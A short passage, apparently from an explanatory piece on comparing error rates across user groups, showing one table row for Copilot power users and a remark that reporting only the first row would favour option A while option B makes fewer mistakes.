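| Copilot, power users | 13.9% | 13.2% |

A team that reported only the first row would recommend A. For Copilot's users, occasional or frequent, B makes fewer mistakes.
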